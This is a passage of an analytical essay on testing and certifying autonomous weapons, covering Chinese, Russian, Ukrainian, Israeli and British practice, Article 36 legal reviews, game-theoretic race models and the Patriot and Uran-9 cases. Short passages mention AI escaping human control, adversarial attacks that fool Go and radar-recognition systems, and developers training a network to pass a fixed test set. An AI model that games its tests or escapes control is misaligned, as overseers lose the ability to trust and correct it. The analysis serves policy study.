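China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have general regulations on testing and assessing equipment. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022) describes their 56 articles, which took effect on 10 February 2022. Minnie Chan of the South China Morning Post quotes a Beijing military researcher, Zhou Chenming, who said their main purpose was to "let the PLA make the final decision", since the PLA uses the weapons. That would protect commanders from manufacturers who exaggerate, but perhaps not from pressure by a general who has promised a new weapon by a certain date.

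More detailed rules cover the goods that factories deliver. *装备检验验收要求* (2023), a military standard from the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department, covers the inspection and acceptance of equipment that the forces have ordered or sent for repair. Military representatives carry out the inspections. They could establish that a batch of loitering munitions matches its product specification, which is verification, but not that the specification suits a real war. China's regulations on equipment research, revised in 2025, also cover quality control, acceptance and safety, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised rules on military equipment research* (2025).

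The Chinese authorities also want weapons delivered quickly. Liu (2021) reports in *New regulations to provide PLA with rapid, combat-oriented equipment deliveries* that analysts expected new procurement rules to get the best weapons to the PLA faster. State media have not reported any pass mark for autonomous weapons in these regulations, but the American directive has none either.

Short deadlines in Chinese contracts are poor evidence that the PLA skips tests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to potential suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and allowed only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying experiments and prototypes. The study found no requests for major weapon systems. The PLA could also spend years testing a prototype after a company delivers it.

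### What Chinese specialists write about reliability

Chinese military journals give a better idea of how specialists there see the problem. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) reviews 130 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16.

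Some of these writers conclude, as the US Department of Defense does, that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may encounter. They complain that trials are expensive and can be dangerous. They also worry about data, because China has not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy add that some military data exist only on paper.

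Many of the writers fear that unreliable systems could attack civilians or Chinese troops, or start an unintended war. They also expect soldiers to avoid weapons they don't trust. A commander with these concerns would want tests even if no regulation required them.

In one respect, though, the articles support the asymmetry claim. Several writers say China lacks adequate standards for testing intelligent weapons, and some say developers are building crewless boats and underwater vehicles without robust standards. If the PLA fields these vehicles, it may in practice require less evidence than its own specialists recommend, because nobody has settled what to require. To change this, the writers call for standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment, and trials of each drone both alone and as part of a swarm.

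Bresnick warns that the writers may not know about the latest secret work and that censorship may affect what they publish. He also counts recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That inference is reasonable, but some of the recommendations may reflect ordinary ambition.

A later review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), found many of the same worries in more than 100 articles that appeared in 16 PLA-linked publications between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles' writers describe a shortage of real data, especially for underwater operations and air combat. They also fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users overlook them. Scholars at the PLA's Army Research Institute have proposed a way to rate how vulnerable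 different AI systems are.

Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or of AI escaping human control, both of which worried the writers Bresnick studied. The PLA may have lost interest in these dangers, but the difference could also come from how the researchers chose articles. Bresnick's search terms paired AI with deterrence, nuclear weapons and strategic stability as well as with weapons in general, so he was likely to find articles about escalation.

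Neither study shows how the PLA tests a particular weapon before fielding it. The PLA's official newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise will hold. Even if it holds, it is not evidence of how well the PLA has tested its weapons.

### Russia, Ukraine and Israel

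Russia puts major weapons through state trials before its forces accept them, but this does not show how demanding the trials are. At a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations gave priority to human control. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes him as adding that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". This suggests that Russia might let a munition choose its own targets where another state would insist on an operator. It is little evidence about testing, because a state can give human control low priority and still test its munitions thoroughly. Answering the question would require trial records, which armed forces rarely release.

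After Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine shortened its approval of new drones through a wartime procedure that lets its defence ministry admit them to service after briefer checks than the peacetime trials. Wood and Hamilton write in *Winning by the Rules* (2026) that Ukraine has shown how armed forces can adapt drones, software and electronic warfare within days.

Ukraine's rapid approval of drones is easier to justify than it would be in peacetime. Its troops suffer for each month of delay, and they soon discover whether a drone flies and whether its radio link survives jamming. The ministry also needs much less evidence about target recognition if an operator picks the target than if the drone searches for its own.

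In 2016, Israel told a UN meeting that legal reviews of new weapons were the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful means of warfare (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Israel has since used AI programs called Lavender and Gospel in Gaza to suggest people and buildings as targets. Analysts check the suggestions, and senior officers make the final decisions.

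Buchan argues that such programs are "means of warfare", and so the kind of equipment Article 36 covers, even though people decide whom to attack. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review a similar program unless the program formed part of a weapon. States usually keep their reviews secret, and Israel's general support for legal reviews does not show how strictly it examined these programs.

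### Britain and its allies

Britain's policy covers all military AI, not only weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, says the ministry must adopt AI quickly and assure Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. The policy makes the ministry's AI subject to national and international law, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It also sets requirements for reliability, safety and security throughout a system's life.

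To put this into practice, each of the ministry's major organisations has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But the second part of *JSP 936*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that telling whether an AI system works takes specialist judgement, which faster procurement does not necessarily provide. It recommends helping the ministry become a better-informed customer and building up a market of trusted companies that can check AI systems. Compliance officers can make little use of a supplier's test report if nobody in the ministry can assess it.

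Britain's allies are trying to agree on common tests. NATO's common airworthiness standards for unmanned aircraft, such as STANAG 4671, cover safe flight but not the choice of targets. In 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI.

The European Defence Agency reports that autonomous systems have no universal certification standard, and that inconsistent criteria make it hard to win approval in several countries. It wants its members' test centres to develop common procedures so that one state can use another's evidence. If ten states each fly a munition on 300 sorties without a failure, each state alone can rule out a failure rate above one in 100. The pooled 3,000 flights rule out a rate above one in 1,000, provided the states tested the same software in the conditions where they mean to use it.

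The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not supply the missing standard.

### Who has to conduct legal reviews?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review a new weapon while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. The duty applies in peace and war, and it binds the protocol's more than 170 parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States and Israel are not parties, so on paper the main rivals of the United States have a treaty duty that the United States does not have.

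Few parties to Additional Protocol I are known to conduct the weapon reviews that Article 36 requires. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries do so, which would leave more than 150 parties with no publicly known practice. In the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), nine states described their procedures: Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. China and Russia are not among them, though either could be reviewing its weapons in secret.

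Lawyers disagree over whether states outside the protocol have a similar duty. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross derives a duty to review from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties must "ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan accepts a narrower version of this argument. He thinks every state must check a weapon against the law of war before fielding it, whereas Article 36 also requires reviews during development and covers all the international law that binds the state.

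### What the lawyers need to know about a network

A reviewer must understand the munition well enough to question the people who built it, but does not have to be an engineer. Buchan expects reviewers to know how developers trained a system, what the tests found and how the weapon is likely to behave. For this munition, they would ask whether the recognition network's training pictures included buses and ambulances, whether the pictures were real or computer-generated, and how often the network mistook a civilian vehicle for a radar vehicle. They would also ask whether the network keeps learning after launch and whether an enemy could alter a bus to make it look like a target.

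Buchan warns that when nobody can explain how a system distinguishes civilians from combatants, its success may be due more to luck than judgement. A long record of success is good evidence of how the system performs under test conditions, but an explanation could help a reviewer judge whether it will perform as well elsewhere. For example, a system tested in the desert may do worse in a forest if it recognises vehicles by the sand around them rather than by their radar antennas.

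When the evidence is inadequate, the reviewer can restrict the weapon instead of rejecting it. Buchan suggests limiting it to defensive use, allowing it only in stable and predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control. Such restrictions narrow the conditions in which the weapon operates, so the legal review can affect how much evidence the certifying authority needs.

Some states may be unable to afford this work. SIPRI (2015) points out that reviewing autonomous weapons requires complex tests and considerable money, which gives states a strong reason to cooperate. A small country that buys twenty munitions is unlikely to fly 3,000 sorties of its own, so its lawyers will probably depend on the seller's figures.

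### When does an update need a new review?

Buchan thinks a modified weapon becomes "new" under Article 36 when the change is material. He gives the example of a program that defends a state's own computer networks. If engineers modify it to pursue attackers into theirs, it needs another review, whereas a drone that they make lighter to save fuel does not. The same test gives these answers for the loitering munition:

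| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter airframe | No | The munition finds and attacks targets as before |
| Operator no longer picks the vehicle | Yes | The munition takes over the choice of target |
| Command lorries join the target list | Probably | It may confuse them with civilian lorries |
| Network retrained to see through new netting | Unclear | Its purpose is the same, but its mistakes may change |

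Britain and Australia would require reviews more often. Britain's defence ministry said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability would lead to further review. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, from the first idea to use in service. Buchan considers this extension unnecessary.

Retraining is the hardest case because it can happen every month. Wood and Hamilton note that small changes to the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Engineers who improve recognition under netting might therefore make the network worse at recognising ambulances. A practical compromise would be to repeat a standard set of tests after each retraining and send the munition back to the lawyers if its mistakes became more frequent or more serious. The set would need regular additions, or developers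 would learn to train the network to pass it.

### Lawyers inside the companies

Wood and Hamilton propose a way for the United States and its NATO allies to speed up reviews without weakening them. Armed forces would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to comment on weapons during design. Wood and Hamilton intend this advice to help with legal review, senior policy review, and test and evaluation, because all three draw on the same evidence. Companies could decide when to ask for advice and would not face another layer of oversight.

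This could prevent expensive mistakes. An adviser might notice in the second month that the munition cannot record why it chose a target. If reviewers found this only when the weapon was ready for use, the company would have to change the design and rework every later version built on it.

The scheme would do less to speed up testing, the slowest part of the work. An adviser can help plan 3,000 sorties, but the army still has to fly them, and Wood and Hamilton agree that bureaucratic reform cannot remove the difficulty of testing learned components. The advisers might also come to see the munition as partly their own work, so someone who spent a year helping to design it should not then decide whether it passes. Since the companies choose when to seek advice, those with the worst designs may ask for the least.

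### Does certification burden one side only?

China's rules require testing and its specialists want more of it, so the public record does not support the assumption that China does without certification. China could still require less evidence than the United States. Suppose China accepts a munition once it has ruled out a failure rate above one in 100, while the United States insists on one in 1,000. With no failures, China would need 300 sorties and the United States 3,000. At ten sorties a day, that would take China 30 days and the United States 300, so China would certify the weapon nine months earlier. Neither state publishes the threshold it would use, so outsiders can't tell whether such a gap exists or which side it favours.

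Alliances are at a disadvantage even when their rivals are just as careful. China can certify a munition once for all its forces, whereas a European manufacturer may have to satisfy several national authorities with different criteria. Shared tests would reduce this burden without lowering any country's standards.

The need for speed also depends on whether a country is at war. The clearest public example of rapid approval comes from Ukraine, which the United States and its allies support, rather than from a rival. The United States could also shorten its procedures in a war, since the directive already lets it waive senior review. Any advantage a rival gained from looser rules would therefore be greatest in the years before a war and in its first months, while the certifying state was still changing its procedures.

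## When would skipping certification give a state an advantage?

A state that skips certification gets its weapons sooner, but they fail more often and cause more accidents. Whether skipping it gives the state an overall advantage depends largely on how long certification would have taken and on when the state has to fight.

### Earlier or more reliable?

Suppose a force of loitering munitions would be worth 100 units a year if every mission succeeded. The army could field it uncertified today, and 60 per cent of missions would succeed. Certification would take two years, but engineers would find and repair enough faults to raise the success rate to 85 per cent. Over *T* years, the uncertified force is worth 60*T* and the certified force 85(*T* − 2). After five years, the uncertified force has provided 300 units and the certified force 255, so the army has gained more by skipping certification.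 The totals are equal after 6.8 years, and from then on the certified force is ahead.

These figures are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them:

| Uncertified success rate | Time needed for certification | Certification wins after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 years | 6.8 years |
| 30% | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 75% | 2 years | 17 years |
| 60% | 1 year | 3.4 years |
| 60% | 10 years | 34 years |

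The ten-year delay is close to Dahm's case, since he thought the missing methods might take a decade or more to develop. Few munitions would stay useful for 34 years against an enemy who adapts, so the state that certifies would probably never catch up. The asymmetry claim is therefore much stronger for systems that nobody yet knows how to certify than for those that need another year of trials.

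Accidents can reverse the uncertified force's 45-unit lead. Suppose the uncertified force has 0.3 serious accidents a year and the certified force has 0.05. Over five years, the army should expect 1.5 accidents without certification and 0.15 with it, because it uses the certified force for only three of those years. Certification is therefore better if each accident loses the army more than 45/1.35, or about 33 units. The loss would be far smaller for a crash in empty desert and might be far larger for a strike on the army's own barracks.

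Armed forces may be willing to accept a higher accident rate in order to skip certification. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, reports that accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of American service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020, and argues that military institutions regard such losses as tragic but unavoidable. But armed forces may not know how large a risk they are accepting. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, a dangerous airflow effect, so its managers could not properly weigh the accident rate. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

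### If war comes in the first two years

The comparison so far assumes that the force is equally useful every year. Suppose instead that it matters only in a single war. If the war comes in the first two years, the state that skipped certification has a force that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the certifying state has no force ready. If the war comes later, the certified force succeeds 85 per cent of the time, 25 points more than the uncertified one. Skipping certification therefore gives a state the better chance of success if the probability that the war comes in the first two years is above 25/85, or about 29 per cent.

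Suppose that certification takes two years and that a state expects war within the next five, with every date equally likely. The state would put the chance of war starting before certification is finished at 40 per cent, and should skip certification. If it expects war within the next ten years instead, the chance is 20 per cent and it should certify. This calculation leaves out the accidents that an uncertified force would have in training before the war.

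The state may be able to avoid this choice by building the munitions now, storing them while testing continues, and using them uncertified only if war breaks out. It would then have the 60 per cent force in an early war and the 85 per cent force in a later one. The waiver for urgent military need in the US directive allows something close to this. However, if testing reveals faults, engineers may have to rebuild the munitions already made. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, and Scharre reports that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called this "acquisition malpractice". Still, paying for some rebuilding may be better than entering a war without the weapon.

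### When the rival can skip too

Skipping certification puts a state ahead only while its rival still certifies, so each state's best choice may depend on the other's. Suppose two states each choose whether to certify their systems or skip certification. A state that skips alone gains *g* from being ahead, and the other loses *l*. Any state that skips also loses *k* from its own failures and accidents. If both certify, each scores zero. If both skip, neither gets ahead and each scores −*k*.

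The table gives one state's scores when *g* is 40 and *l* is 50:

| Cost of skipping, *k* | Both certify | It skips alone | It certifies alone | Both skip | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | −50 | −20 | Skip, whatever the rival does |
| 45 | 0 | −5 | −50 | −45 | Do the same as the rival |
| 60 | 0 | −20 | −50 | −60 | Certify, whatever the rival does |

When *k* is smaller than both *g* and *l*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by skipping certification whatever the other does, so both skip, and both end up worse off than if both had certified.

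When *k* lies between *g* and *l*, game theorists call the game a *stag hunt*. Each state would skip certification to avoid falling behind, but not to get ahead. With *k* at 45, a state should certify if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A stag hunt arises only if states fear falling behind more than they value being ahead, which is plausible for states content with their position. If they valued being ahead more, each would want to skip only if the other certified.

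When *k* is larger than both *g* and *l*, certification is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, so the state can certify without trusting its rival.

The two states may also have different values of *k*. Suppose a government that tolerates accidents has a *k* of 20 and its rival has a *k* of 60. The tolerant government skips certification, the rival certifies, and the rival loses 50. Dahm feared this asymmetry. But the rival would lose 60 if it also skipped, so certifying is still its better choice. It could reduce its loss by certifying faster, which is roughly what Dahm proposed.

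In a US AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) dates the strategy to 9 January 2026. Imperfect alignment here means AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also listed test and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as operational risks. If he is right that *k* is small, the United States should hurry. In a stag hunt, though, saying so in public could persuade a rival that the United States will skip certification, which would give the rival a reason to skip it too. Scharre advises states to avoid messages of this kind, including talk of an arms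 race.

Real states choose repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. If the scores are annual and *k* is 20, a state that skips certification alone gains 20 a year compared with mutual certification until its rival follows, and then each loses 20 a year. If the rival follows after two years, the state that skipped first is 20 units worse off by the end of the fifth year. Over those five years, it comes out ahead only if the rival takes more than two and a half years to follow.

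Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more elaborate game of this type, in which two AI firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play that neither firm would want to abandon on its own. At moderate risk, restraint is also an equilibrium, and at high risk it is the only one. These three cases correspond roughly to the rows of the table. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even research that moves almost as fast as development doesn't eliminate the racing equilibrium. If the same holds for weapons, better verification methods alone might not persuade rival states to wait for them.

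### A race to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) present the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for the race to build the first powerful AI, but say it can apply to other races with a large prize for finishing first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

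A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

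*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if this exceeds 1.

More rivals or more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. With *μ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, two teams would take no risk, while five would run a 60 per cent risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

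| Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its nearest rival is close behind. As *μ* increases, close races become less common, but the chance that every team is weak falls even faster. Knowing rivals' capabilities can therefore make the race more dangerous, although at lower enmity it can make the race safer, as the last row shows.

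Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to military technology and added luck, so that the state with the highest score is likely but not certain to win. They found that public information is riskier than private information only when small leads are very likely to decide the race. In their main example, public information becomes riskier when giving up a tenth of full safety raises a state's chance of winning an even race from 50 per cent to more than about 65 per cent. Fielding a munition a few months early seldom decides a contest between large states, so revealing capabilities may well reduce the risk.

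A mistaken belief about a rival can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", while the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. This is better evidence that false estimates cause build-ups than that they cause careless testing. Still, the belief that China skips certification, which its published rules do not support, could similarly push the United States into a race that China had not begun.

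Theory and experiment both suggest that the state that is behind deserves particular attention. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is not very capable, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The participants were playing a game, not making defence policy, but the fear of falling behind is the same one that produces a stag hunt.

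Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they let firms respond to each other over time. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to abandon restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when disaster risk is high, firms would stop if and only if their rivals did, but imperfect monitoring turns the contest into a war of attrition. It may therefore help for states to reveal how they test their weapons but not how well the weapons perform. Scharre recommends that states voluntarily be open about their testing procedures, but accepts that they will keep some technical details secret.

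The race model fits certification imperfectly. A munition that attacks a bus is a disaster for the passengers, but it doesn't reduce both governments' payoffs to zero, and the first state to field a munition doesn't win a permanent prize. In the formula *c* − *s*, every precaution also reduces performance, but a test that finds a fault in the seeker can make the munition both safer and more likely to hit its target.

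### Technology Roulette

Even a state that wins such a race may end up less safe. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, makes this argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that it is not the same as security, because a stronger force may deter attacks but not accidents. He expects complex and opaque new technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and opportunities for sabotage, and thinks nobody can estimate these risks reliably.

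He adds that other states usually acquire a new technology soon after its inventor does, and that their safety standards are likely to be lower than American ones. The United States then faces their accidents as well as its own. In the two-state game, suppose each state also loses 30 when its rival skips. With *k* at 20, each state now loses 50 instead of 20 when both skip. Skipping is still the better choice for each, because certifying its own weapons doesn't protect it from its rival's accidents. If technology spreads quickly, the lead that justified skipping will also be short.

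Danzig doubts that keeping a person in the loop helps much. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) gives the example of a coding error that confuses inert training ammunition with live rounds. The person in charge would find out only after giving the order to fire. Danzig recommends planning for accidents, designing systems that fail less harmfully, and working with opponents to help them control their own technology. In the game, that help is worth giving if it reduces the 30-unit harm by more units than it takes to provide.

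### Will commanders use it?

The worked comparison assumes that the army uses the uncertified munition on every mission. If commanders trust it for fewer than 85 per cent of the missions on which they would use the certified version, its five-year total falls below 255 and the advantage disappears. That is little reluctance compared with that of F-16 pilots, who might have switched off Auto GCAS after one false recovery. According to the U.S. Air Force study, Dahm himself wrote that the gains from autonomy would require "certifiable trust".

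Commanders may also use an unreliable weapon, but supervising it takes attention. In *Ready, Fire, Aim*, Air Force officers Browne, Harp and colleagues (2025) object to plans for large numbers of autonomous combat aircraft. They warn that a fighter pilot who has to supervise unpredictable robotic wingmen will have less attention for the fight. An enemy could also remove several of those wingmen at once by shooting down the pilot who controls them.

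A certificate creates this kind of trust only if earlier certificates proved reliable. If an authority hurriedly approves three bad munitions, commanders will doubt the fourth, even if the evidence for it is excellent.

### What the enemy finds first

The 60 per cent success rate may also fall once the enemy has studied the weapon. If it drops below 49 per cent after the first year and the certified weapon keeps its 85 per cent, certification gives the better result over five years. Browne and colleagues cite KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do but lost more than 97 per cent of its games against opponents using strategies designed to exploit it. They also cite researchers who caused systems that recognise targets in radar images to misclassify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time, without needing to know how the systems worked.

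Such results are a good reason to have a red team attack a munition before the enemy does. They are weaker evidence for certification, because a munition with the same faults might still pass the usual tests. Browne and colleagues go further and consider the problems nearly insurmountable, though a few striking failures cannot establish this. If they are right, certified and uncertified systems would be equally useless.

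Testing finds faults, and a state can test without certifying. Suppose a rival tests for one year and then fields a munition that succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Over five years it gets 300 units, the same as if it had fielded the 60 per cent version immediately, and it probably has fewer accidents. This rival is more worrying than one that does no testing, because it avoids the delay of formal certification while keeping much of the reliability.

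### When failure is cheap

Skipping certification can make sense for cheap weapons, because an army can replace the ones that fail. Browne and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of inexpensive uncrewed aircraft, which can take risks that would otherwise fall on pilots. If an uncertified munition costs $20,000 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, each success costs about $33,300. A certified munition that succeeds 85 per cent of the time matches that cost per success at a price of about $28,300. If certification adds more than about $8,300 to the price of each munition, the army would do better to launch more of the uncertified kind.

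Mass production spreads the cost of certification. A $50 million programme adds $50,000 to each of 1,000 munitions, but only $500 to each of 100,000. In this example, certification pays for itself at about 6,000 munitions, provided the design stays the same. Frequent redesigns are therefore a better argument than low price against certifying cheap weapons. A low price makes it easier for the army to write off a munition that lands in a field, but it doesn't reduce the harm done by one that attacks a bus.

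Using a weapon in war provides evidence of how well it works and how to improve it, as Ukraine's rapid changes to its drones suggest. Suppose engineers use reports from the front to raise the uncertified munition's success rate from 60 per cent to 70 in the second year, 80 in the third and 85 after that. It earns 380 units over five years, and the certified munition never catches up unless it improves as well. This favours a state that is already fighting, has good records of what its munitions hit, and can send corrected software to the front quickly. An army at peace gets no such reports. If it skips certification ten years before a war and does little testing of its own, its munition may enter that war with most of its original faults.

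## How have thinly tested autonomous systems performed in war and trials?

The success rates in the comparison of early and late fielding were invented, and real cases offer a check on them. It is a rough check, because no two forces in these cases differ only in whether they certified their weapons. Many systems that reporters call autonomous also leave the choice of target to a person:

| System | Who or what picked the target | What else the machine did |
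|---|---|---|
| Patriot air-defence missile, Iraq war, 2003 | Software classified it, and the crew fired | Tracked aircraft and missiles |
| Uran-9 armed ground vehicle, Syria | A remote operator | Very little |
| Small self-guiding attack drones, Ukraine | Usually the pilot | Flew the last stretch after losing the radio link |
| Hornet attack drone, Ukraine | Accounts differ | Flew and homed in despite jamming |
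| US Navy drone boats, California, 2025 | Not at issue | Steered themselves |

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot missile system had been tested and had been in service since the early 1980s when the US Army took it to the Iraq war. On 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, killing both crew members. In a second incident, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

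The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains the first error. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile and their failure to answer an identification signal. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent towards base. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own, not that it ran without human control. The battery's crew saw a symbol showing a missile coming straight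 at them and fired, as their rules allowed.

The software met its specification, but the specification was too broad for a war against Iraq, so this was mainly a failure of validation.

According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley (2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army Research Laboratory study. The difference affects how much blame falls on the crew, who would have had some time to question the software's classification in a minute but almost none in ten seconds.

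Hawley also found that earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify what it tracked. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and instructors did not teach crews about it. The Army assumed operators would catch the software's mistakes, but no one tested whether they could, and they were trained to react quickly and trust the system. When the Army later tested upgraded software, crews still attacked friendly aircraft far too often. The request to release that software mostly left out the problem.

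*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when soldiers give no feedback until end-stage tests, too late to change the basic design. Late feedback may explain how Patriot acquired some of its faults, but it explains less well why they went uncorrected, because the Army had years of test reports to act on.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But two of the 11 American engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the rate was about one shoot-down per 20,500 sorties. The Army would have had to fly friendly aircraft past the batteries some 61,500 times without a shoot-down to rule out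 a rate that high. A trial of 1,000 sorties would have had a 95 per cent chance of ending without one.

The tests did better than this because misclassifications are more common than shoot-downs, and testers can see misclassifications without anyone firing, so the Army had useful evidence before the war. Skipping certification did not cause these deaths, and more testing would not have prevented them unless someone had acted on the results.

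Friendly fire brought down another jet in Kuwait in 2026, during the war with Iran, but this time no one died. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* treats the incident as a warning about AI and quotes a retired service member who found it puzzling. The incident is comparable to the Patriot cases only if software misidentified the jet. People have shot down friendly aircraft without help from software, so the loss alone is not evidence about autonomy.

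### Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is an uncrewed Russian ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon. Its designers meant operators to control it from up to three kilometres away. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) summarises a conference talk about its trial in Syria by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute. Among low buildings, the control range fell to between 300 and 500 metres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon sometimes failed to fire, and it could fire only when the vehicle was standing still.

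Bendett qualifies the account with "if true". It is more believable because Anisimov was criticising his own ministry's equipment, although a research institute can also benefit from showing that more research is needed.

Russia had tested the vehicle before sending it to Syria. A published video shows it on a large open field with a few obstacles, where a radio link is much easier to maintain than between houses. The video also shows the cannon firing only when the vehicle is stationary, so at least one of the faults was visible before deployment. Like the munition tested in desert and used in a forest, the vehicle was tested in conditions unlike those on the battlefield.

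The Uran-9 provides little evidence about uncertified autonomy, because a person drove it and aimed its weapons. Its worst fault was losing contact with its operator. Russian developers responded by working on more autonomy, which would let the vehicle keep operating without a link but would also require far more evidence to certify. The Russian army still adopted the Uran-9, according to Task & Purpose. *From Hype to Humiliation*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, claims that one later broke down before it reached combat.

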